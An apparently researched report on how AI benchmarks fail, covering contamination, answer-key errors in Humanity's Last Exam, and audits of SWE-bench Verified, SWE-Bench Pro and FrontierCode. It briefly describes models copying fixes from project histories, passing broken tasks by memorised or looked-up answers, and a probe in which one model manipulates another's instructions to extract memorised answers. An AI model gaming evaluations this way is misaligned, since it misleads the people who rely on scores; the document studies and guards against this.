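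To test for contamination, Islam and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess a hidden wrong option, much as Reddy and Karmakar did. The models saw the question and any options listed before the hidden one. Since an exact match on a long sentence is unlikely, they used only questions whose options were short phrases, numbers or formulas. All three models guessed correctly much less often on FLAME's questions than on those from three older benchmarks: the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), xFinBench and BizBench.

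A correct guess is evidence of memorisation only if the option is hard to work out. Numerical options are often easy to work out. After 10%, 20% and 30%, most people would guess 40%. Islam and colleagues suspect that such patterns explain the few correct guesses on their own questions. The older benchmarks may have more of these patterns, which would explain part of the difference without memorisation. Repeating the test with a model that predates the older benchmarks would help check this, because its correct guesses could only come from patterns.

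The low rate on FLAME is also to be expected, since its questions didn't exist when the models were trained. It doesn't show whether the rate will stay low after Islam and colleagues publish the questions, as they plan to, or whether practice on similar questions would raise a model's score. Two of the three models helped to make the benchmark, Gemini by writing the questions and Claude by checking them. If anything, that should have made the wrong options easier for them to guess, but it may also give them an advantage on the test.

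### Comparing scores from different versions

When the questions change, a score can change even if the model doesn't. SWE-rebench had 48 tasks in January 2026 and a new set of 57 in February. These are the scores of five models that took both, with some of the January figures from AI-Radar (2026):

| Model | January | February | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
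| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

All five models are very unlikely to have improved this much in a month. Besides replacing the tasks, the team had removed a limit of 80 steps per task, dropped a worked example from the prompt and added the function names mentioned above. The two Kimi models also swapped places, though with so few tasks that may be chance.

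LiveBench, which covers reasoning, mathematics, coding, data analysis and language, is designed to change in difficulty. *LiveBench* presents frequent updates as a defence against contamination, and the makers' description in LLM Stats' *LiveBench 20241125* promises monthly changes and harder versions of the tasks over time. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* explains that each release has a fixed set of tasks, so scores within a release are comparable. Websites that pool published scores can mix results from different releases. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *LiveBench Leaderboard* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 80.7% and Claude Fable 5 at 78.3%, but put the much older o3-mini first at 84.6%, presumably because that score came from an easier version.

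The usual remedy is to keep some questions from one version to the next. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions in spring, and its makers replace half of them in autumn. A developer tests its old model in spring and its new one in autumn:

| | 50 shared questions | 50 other questions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, spring version | 40 correct | 40 correct | 80% |
| New model, autumn version | 40 correct | 25 correct | 65% |

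The two models did equally well on the questions they both answered, so the new model's total is 15 points lower entirely because of the replaced half. If the new questions had been as hard as the old ones, the new model should have got about 40 of those right too, and scored about 80%.

If two models are compared on 50 shared questions and their marks have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores on those questions has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so they could tie despite a real gap of about 10 points. More shared questions make the comparison more precise. LiveCodeBench keeps its old problems in each new release, so its sixth release contains all 880 problems of the fifth plus 175 new ones.

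The shared questions are the ones that have been public the longest. If the new model had trained on them, its 40 correct answers could hide a real decline. The makers could keep the shared questions secret and publish the rest, although this brings back some of the problems of a private test set. Or they could run the old model on the autumn questions. If it also gets about 25 of the 50 new ones right, the questions are harder and the new model is no worse. The old model must still be available and unchanged, which is easier to ensure with an open-weight model than with one on its developer's servers. Rerunning it also costs money, and SWE-rebench's February table lists about 60 earlier entries without a score.

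## The case for expert-written and audited questions: broad-knowledge tests

Keeping questions secret or replacing them every month does not correct errors in the answer key. On another view, a benchmark lasts and its scores are meaningful mainly because experts wrote the questions and other people checked them. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-written benchmarks seem to saturate more slowly, which fits this view. But experts also tend to write harder questions, and difficulty alone would delay saturation.

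### How to validate a knowledge question

An answer key starts as one person's belief, so other experts in the field test it by answering the question without seeing the key. If they reach the same answer, the question is probably clear and the key is probably right. Skilled people from other fields then try the question with web access, and if most of them fail, answering it takes more than a web search. Reviewers also check the question writer's written solution for mistakes.

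GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, used this design for 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The question writers had PhDs or were working on them. One expert answered each question and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a second expert answered the new version. Three people with expertise in other fields also tried to answer it. They could search the web freely but not use AI assistants, and they spent over half an hour per question on average.

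Experts in the right field chose the answer marked correct 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they later recognised as their own. Outsiders chose it 34% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The experts' remaining 26% includes both faulty questions and gaps in their knowledge, so it is a rough upper limit on the share of bad questions. Most developers came to report scores on GPQA Diamond, a stricter subset of 198 questions that both experts got right and most outsiders got wrong. Models have since caught up, and *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy evaluations.

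### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to be much harder. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a first version with 3,000 questions, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the current public version, which has 2,500. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice. The rest need a short exact answer, which a language model compares with the answer key.

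The makers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A question had to pass through these stages:

1. The contributor wrote a question, an answer and a full solution, and software put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed.
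2. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field graded the question and suggested improvements. This left about 6,000 candidates.
3. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. They published 2,500 questions and kept others private, to check whether developers were tuning models to the public ones.

HLE's reviewers did not have to verify the whole solution, and mostly judged whether a question followed the guidelines. HLE therefore lacked GPQA's main safeguard of having independent experts answer every question. After release, HLE's makers offered rewards for reporting errors. They also removed questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, if a person confirmed that the answer was easy to find.

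### What the audits found

Before release, HLE's makers hired students from top American universities to solve samples of 200 questions. When a student disagreed with the answer key, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. The makers also ran a review of biology, chemistry and health questions after criticism from FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science. FutureHouse had used some outside experts and an AI agent that searches the literature to check HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* report the results.

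The largest audit comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, answer and solution, while several models attempted the question eight times. In-house experts then decided on each question. If a question was faulty but fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them.

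| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HLE's makers, final estimate | Sample of 200, all subjects | Experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% |
| HLE's makers, targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed on about 18% |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Literature contradicted about 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

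These audits used different standards of proof. HLE's makers let question writers defend their answers and required several experts. They say their figure would have been 25% instead of 18%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert had been enough. Requiring several experts is reasonable, because one reviewer can easily miss an old paper that settles the matter.

They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and can't be found in the literature. That may be true, but it makes those questions less useful, because outsiders who can't check an answer can't tell rare knowledge from a mistake.

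Zhai and colleagues set the strictest standard. They accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, so their 689 uncertain questions are not necessarily wrong. Some of the 1,143 revised questions had correct answer keys and needed changes only to the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

Their test results can be used to estimate how many revisions affected scores. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole set of text-only questions, and 38.04 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the other two.

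So the share of HLE questions with faults that affect scoring is plausibly between 15% and 30%. If 20% of the answer keys were wrong, a perfect model would score only about 80%. A test with that many errors can look unsaturated long after models can answer its sound questions, so errors may partly explain why HLE has lasted as a benchmark.

The errors also make models look overconfident, because HLE counts some justified confidence as a fault. Models state their confidence in each answer, and calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and their actual accuracy. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28.

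The corrections to HLE raised the seven models' scores by 7.8 to 11.5 points and broke one tie, but otherwise left their order the same. Corrections to GSM8K changed the ranking much more, but the seven models' scores on HLE were spread over 20 points.

One reason for caution is that models helped find the faults and suggest the repairs. If this led the experts towards answers that models tend to give, scores would rise even where the new answer key was no better. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models that were tested, although Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained less than most of the others.

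### Why choosing questions that models fail gathers errors

Ríos traces HLE's errors to the filter in the first stage. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong keys, and that the models solve 80% of the sound ones:

- Of the 950 sound questions, the models solve 760, so 190 pass the filter.
- Of the 50 questions with wrong keys, nearly all pass, because a model that answers correctly doesn't match the key.
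- The test then has about 240 questions, of which 50, or 21%, are faulty.

More generally, if e is the share of candidates with wrong keys and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

faulty share of the test = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

Better models make the problem worse:

| Share of sound questions the models solve | Faulty share of the test, if 5% of candidates are faulty |
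|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |

When a model independently reaches the keyed answer, that is some evidence that the key is right, but the filter discards exactly those questions.

By HLE's own figures, its filter rejected about 81% of 70,000 attempts and passed 13,000 questions. If 15.4% of the questions that passed were faulty, that would be about 2,000 questions, or less than 3% of all attempts. This calculation is rough, since many attempts were probably new versions of the same question and human reviewers later removed or improved some questions. But it suggests that HLE could have ended up with this many errors even if its contributors were careful.

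Letting contributors revise a question until the models fail can also create errors, because making it ambiguous works as well as making it harder. HLE's makers encouraged some revisions, such as adding answer options when a model had reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

If the filter is to blame, many faulty questions should be fairly ordinary ones that passed it only because of their faults, so they should be easier than the rest of the test once corrected. Zhai and colleagues' results fit this. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the corrected questions, and its other scores imply about 40% on the rest. For Grok 4.1 the figures are 43% and about 24%, and the other five models also did better on the corrected questions. But the same pattern would appear if the corrections favoured the models' answers, or if some of the uncertain questions had wrong answer keys.

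FLAME, the model-written benchmark of Islam and colleagues, used a model in the opposite way, to confirm answers, and experts who checked a sample found only about 1.5% of the answers wrong. Textbook questions are easier to get right than HLE's, so the two error rates are not directly comparable. Still, a benchmark's error rate may depend more on how its makers select questions than on whether experts write them.

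Independent experts can remove most of the errors that the filter lets in. Two experts could separately answer the 240 questions from the example, and the test would keep only those on which both reach the keyed answer. If each expert does so on 80% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones, 190 × 0.8² ≈ 122 sound questions and 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 faulty ones remain, so the faulty share falls from 21% to about 0.4%. This also removes 68 sound questions, which are probably among the hardest. The calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent, but two experts who learned the same misconception would both accept the same wrong key.

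### How the filter lowers some models' scores

The filter is also unfair to the models used for filtering. Suppose models A and B each solve 500 of 1,000 sound questions, but only 300 of these are the same. If the makers filter with A, they keep the 500 questions that A failed, of which B can solve 200. B then scores 40% and A scores 0%, although the two are equally good.

In practice A would score a little above zero, because a model's answers vary between runs. On HLE, the four main filter models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). GPT-5, which came out after HLE, scored 25.3%. Much of that gap is surely real progress, but some of it may come from the filter. The HLE paper warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

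The handicap is hard to measure. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1 on the full set. Either the filter lowered o1's score only a little, or o1 was the stronger model and the filter removed its lead. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by leaving the models used in the filter out of the ranking.

### Newer and cleaner tests

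HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI put together. Half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) published these results in October:

| Model | Reasoning (500 questions) | Knowledge (500 questions) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

All of Opus's lead comes from the knowledge half, where it scores 8 points higher, since the two models tie on the reasoning half. The 8-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points, or less in a paired comparison, so it is unlikely to be chance. The size of the overall lead depends on how the makers mixed the two kinds of questions. Someone choosing a model for mathematical work would learn more from the separate scores than from the totals.

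The models take HLE-Diamond without tools, which probably explains part of the difference between the two halves. With enough time a model can often work out the answer to a reasoning question, but it can't work out how many tendons a hummingbird's bone supports if it never learned the fact. Wrong answer keys may also contribute, because a reviewer can redo a derivation but may find only one source for an obscure fact, or none. Zhai and colleagues left most of the doubtful humanities questions unresolved because they could not check them reliably.

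HLE-Diamond is public, so it can still be contaminated even though experts have checked it. HLE also has two private sets in reserve, one of them from contributors who sent in questions after the release. An announced version, HLE-Rolling, will be updated continually with corrections and new questions.

CritPt v2, a private benchmark of research-level physics, has 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis scores models on only 40 of them. It dropped the 30 that seven leading models had all solved in each of five attempts. This filter is much less strict than HLE's, since it keeps questions that only some of the models solved. But a question with a wrong answer key would almost certainly remain, so the filter can raise the share of faulty questions by a factor of up to 70/40 = 1.75. If two of the 70 questions were faulty, they would make up 3% of the full set and 5% of the subset.

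Dropping these questions doesn't disadvantage any of the seven models relative to the others, because each loses the same 30 correct answers. A model outside the group may gain, since it might have failed some of the 30. The filter also makes leads look bigger. On the subset, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both could solve all 30 dropped questions, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set, and the lead would shrink from 11 points to about 6. With only 40 questions, the 11-point lead has a standard error of up to 10 points and could easily be due to chance.

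AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 private questions, tests what models know and whether they admit it when they don't. If its answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as both an error and a hallucination. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and erroneous questions, removed those that were saturated or already public, and added new ones. Scores on its combined index fell by 2 points on average, with a median fall of 0.6. Correcting keys should raise scores and removing easy questions should lower them, so two large effects could have nearly cancelled out, and the small change doesn't show that the old version had few errors.

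Models can now find errors that experts missed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right. Several answers were first marked wrong but turned out to be correct, because the model had found mistakes in the human solutions.

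When a highly accurate model disagrees with the answer key, that is a good reason to recheck the key. But rechecking only the disagreements can raise the model's score but never lower it, because a wrong answer that matches a faulty key still counts as correct. Auditors can reduce this bias by also rechecking a random sample of the matching answers and by not telling the experts which answer came from the model.

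## Checking coding benchmarks: from SWE-bench Verified to tests of mergeable code

A knowledge question normally has one right answer, but programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. Coding benchmarks therefore run a model's code against tests instead of comparing it with an answer key. Faulty tests do as much damage as a faulty key. They can reject a correct program or accept a wrong one.

### From bug report to benchmark task

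Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report bugs as "issues". A programmer who has fixed one submits a pull request, a proposed change that usually includes new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, turns these records from 12 Python projects into tasks:

1. The benchmark's makers pick an issue that a merged pull request resolved, and go back to the code as it stood just before the fix.
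2. They run the project's tests on the code before and after the fix. Tests that change from failing to passing show whether the bug is gone. Tests that pass both times show whether everything else still works.
3. The model gets the issue and the old code but not the pull request, and its fix must pass both groups of hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a good task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One of the library's functions crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test checks that the function now returns 2*x/(x-1), so any proper fix will pass.

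A task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn works much less well. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The programmers who handled the report phased the setting out, and the test checks for the exact text of a warning they agreed on while discussing the pull request. A model would fail if it made the setting work or worded the warning differently.

In 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 Python developers look for such faults in 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers each gave a task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how vague its description was and one for how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded the task if any of them gave it a 2 or a 3 or flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Developers flagged 61.1% of tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions.

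About 539 tasks remained, and OpenAI chose 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the long ones as it could. Even so, the developers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer more than an hour, and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes. A score on SWE-bench Verified therefore mostly measures the ability to make small repairs.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from leaving out long tasks. The reviewers kept 31.7% of tasks. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those, they account for roughly 10.5 points of its original score. The other 5.5 points would then come from discarded tasks, of which it solved only about 8%. The reviewers therefore discarded some solvable tasks, as OpenAI expected from such a strict rule.

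### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, so it reviewed the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults: 35.5% had tests that were too strict, 18.8% had tests that checked for something the description left out, and 5.1% had other problems.

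The pylint task with the unmentioned function `get_annotation` is one of the overly strict ones. The issue asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, to read Python's type hints. The programmer who fixed it put part of the code in `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file. A model's code could therefore read every type hint correctly and still fail all of that file's tests, including those unrelated to the function.

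A SymPy task has the other common fault, which is that its tests check behavior the task description doesn't mention. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. With n = 5, p = 17 and a = 289 (17 × 17), for instance, 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0. The task description covers only this issue, but the original pull request resolved two others as well, and it also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, so models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

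The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect model would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. The other 56 audited tasks were sound and hard for o3. Models better than o3 would presumably solve nearly everything that o3 solved consistently, so little more than those 56 tasks could distinguish between them.

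All 82 faulty tasks had got past three reviewers in 2024. The later engineers had the advantage of starting from tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to be faulty. Tasks with lenient tests would rarely have been among the 138, though, because a model tends to pass them every time.

### What the models remembered

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including the Django task with the unmentioned parameter `edit_only`. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months.

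This led OpenAI to look for memorised fixes across the whole benchmark by having one model prompt others. GPT-5 received a task's ID, description, original fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal details of the task. It could rephrase its questions, change the other model's standing instructions, or write the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much specific information the other model had revealed, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. Because GPT-5 had been given the answer and might have leaked it, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

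The models questioned were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI published one example from each, and some examples are more convincing than others.

The best evidence comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which was given only the ID of a Django task and produced the subject of the issue, the corrected pattern for checking usernames, and the exact line numbers of the change. A good programmer could work out the pattern after reading the issue, but nobody could infer the line numbers from an ID.

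GPT-5.2 had a hint that the login code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It correctly added that the same should apply when the password is missing, which wasn't in the hint. But it put the new lines too early in the method, where they would lock out some users who log in with an email address. So it seems to have remembered what the fix contained, but not exactly where it went.

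The example from Claude Opus 4.5 clearly shows that the model had memorised some of the astronomy library Astropy, but not that it had seen the fix. Opus quoted a passage of Astropy's code word for word, including the programmer's comment. The fix deleted that passage, so the passage was part of the old code, which a model can read anyway when it attempts the task.

The probe makes it likely that contamination is common among developers. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks produced strong evidence of this kind, so the probe doesn't show how many points contamination adds to anyone's score.

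### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. These tasks require longer work than those in SWE-bench Verified, but Scale AI likewise used software to collect them from the histories of existing projects.

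The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. For example, one task from the forum software NodeBB requires letting users register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies an email address, so a model could pass without implementing the main feature.

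In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, a solution must reproduce a bug to pass the tests. The project's "is not one of" check mistakenly behaved exactly like "is one of". For example, 3 is not in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], so the check should return true, but the test expects false. The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old test.

Scale AI had tried to prevent faults like the one in pylint by adding a list of requirements to each task, much as SWE-rebench now supplies function names. According to the forum post, Scale AI's lists often include details that no test checks. The lists also change what the benchmark measures, because a model given the outline of the solution has less to work out.

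OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

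The engineers knew the benchmark's typical faults and saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have made them quick to find something wrong. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they called a sound task broken. But the engineers did not see any faulty tasks that the filter missed.

OpenAI also had a reason to dislike the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on it, against 64 to 84 on other tests. But the forum post had reached much the same conclusion in February, and one of its readers checked the full set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

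Scale AI does not seem to have replied publicly. The Decoder quotes no response from the company, and the reader who had checked the full set reported the problems in the benchmark's code repository and got no reply.

### How broken tasks change a score

The best model passed 587 of 731 tasks, or 80.3%. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of its passes, or 8 points of its score, came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 passes, or 14 points, came from broken ones. These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of them, they rise to 15 and 21 points.

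A model may still deserve its pass on a broken task if the fault is that the tests check too little, since such tests accept complete solutions as well as poor ones. But the agents put only 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4%. Subtracting these leaves at least 4 or 5 points from tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. In one task from the OpenLibrary project, the description calls for a single space, but the hidden test expects two. A model can pass such a task by guessing luckily, remembering the answer or looking it up. Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying fixes from the project's record of changes. It is also possible that the reviewers were wrong to call some of these tasks broken.

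Strict tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them, so the two could roughly cancel out in the average. They would still distort the comparison between models. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks, and that model A can really do 70% of each kind of task and model B 50%:

| Tasks | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 sound tasks | 49 | 35 |
| 20 with tests so strict that nobody passes | 0 | 0 |
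| 10 with tests so lenient that everybody passes | 10 | 10 |
| Total score | 59% | 45% |

The benchmark shows a gap of 14 points instead of the real 20, because the two models' scores differ only on the sound tasks. If B had also memorised the fixes for the 20 strict tasks, it would score 65% and overtake A.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, whoever runs a coding leaderboard should publish audit results, hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks, if one exists. This would have helped with SWE-Bench Pro, where users spent months comparing totals that included the flipt task. The rule doesn't supply better tasks, however, and after its second audit OpenAI called for experienced developers to write tasks specifically for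 new benchmarks.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had already begun to build one. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own code, spending over 40 hours on each, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark assesses whether the maintainer would merge the model's change, which requires more than passing the tests. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by the evaluation group METR in which models that did well on the older benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers would have refused.

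The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. A model also gets the project's guidelines on style and testing, and has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. (Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, spells out its requirements in much more detail.) Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the work, and several kinds of check:

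| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| The change works | Ordinary tests, which a language model may first adapt to the solution |
| Nothing else breaks | The project's own build, tests and style checks |
| The model's own tests are useful | They must fail on the original, unfixed code |
| The change isn't too broad | Limits on which files and how many lines it may touch |
| The code is well written | A language model reviews it against a written criterion |

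The adapted tests address the pylint problem. If the model being tested calls its function something other than `get_annotation`, the language model that adapts the tests can change the name before the test runs. But it may change the test too much and let a wrong solution pass. The check on the tests a model writes itself is useful but easy to satisfy, because a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code whatever else it checks.

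Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose readability carries 20% of the weight and isn't a blocker. A solution that fails only on readability scores 80%. If the maintainer had made readability a blocker, the same solution would score zero.

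### How Cognition checks the graders

The task's author first has to check the rubric in two ways. They act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to get a passing score with a solution they know is wrong. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. Then the author writes a correct solution that differs from the reference one, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. These checks cover both ways a test can err, passing wrong solutions and failing correct ones, and would probably have caught the flaws in both the NodeBB and pylint tasks.

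The author also writes four solutions of different quality, which should get clearly different scores. A more experienced contributor reviews the task, then a Cognition researcher does. The researchers also try to solve a random sample of the tasks themselves.

Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but in one place the figure refers to how often the grader accepts wrong solutions, and in another to all grading errors. The comparison also relies on Cognition's own judgement of which solutions were correct. It supports the claim that the grading is better than SWE-Bench Pro's, but not much more.

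Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics are subjective, because the maintainer decides which criteria are blockers and how much the others weigh. In one of their examples, a task from a C++ project requires a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print all warnings. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly to the same place. The output is identical, but the solution fails a blocker. The blocker is reasonable, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of these warnings. Another maintainer might have merged the change and tidied it up afterwards, or asked for a correction. Cognition could test how much the scores depend on personal taste by having two maintainers of the same project mark the same solutions independently.

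### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method and makes the tasks harder. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If the description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the model should fix both. This resembles the SymPy fault because the tests check something the description doesn't mention. Here, however, a careful programmer is supposed to be able to infer the missing requirement from the code. Whether that is true of each criterion is again a matter of judgement.

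Artificial Analysis reports 132 tasks, all private. They come from public projects, so a model may have seen the original fixes. But in 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers found cases the project had overlooked. A memorised fix is therefore less likely to be enough. In version 1.1, a run also scored zero if the model had looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

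Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
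| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores has grown from 11 points to 28. The added blockers alone could account for some of this growth. If one model meets each blocker 95% of the time and another 90%, independently, they pass 70% and 48% of tasks with 7 blockers. With 10 blockers, which is 43% more, they pass 60% and 35%. Both scores fall, and the weaker model's falls more, although neither model has changed. So the low scores on version 2.0 partly reflect a stricter rule for combining the criteria.

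With 132 tasks, the difference between the top two models has a standard error of up to 6 points, so Claude Opus 5.5's 2.7-point lead may well be due to chance. Its 17-point lead over Grok 4.7 is much too large to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark in its own scaffold and got 46% for Opus and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, very close to Cognition's figures. Its score for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 28%, well above Cognition's 19.3%, but it may have tested a different version of the model.

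Cognition also sells one of the models in the table, SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, which put the model within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. Seven weeks later, SWE-2 scored 23.9% on version 2.0 and dropped from third of the eight models to sixth. Its expected score was about 35%, based on the results of the models just above and below it on version 1.1.

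We would expect that if SWE-2's training had suited version 1.1 better than it suited coding in general. It could happen without any leak, since a company that spends months defining good code for a benchmark will probably train its own model towards the same standard. But Kimi K3, the model Cognition built SWE-2 from, fell just as far, so SWE-2 may have inherited its weakness on the new tasks. Cognition deserves some credit for publishing the result, but its tasks are private, so outsiders cannot audit them as the forum post did with SWE-Bench Pro.

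## Checking research-reproduction benchmarks: rubrics, reruns and unpublished questions

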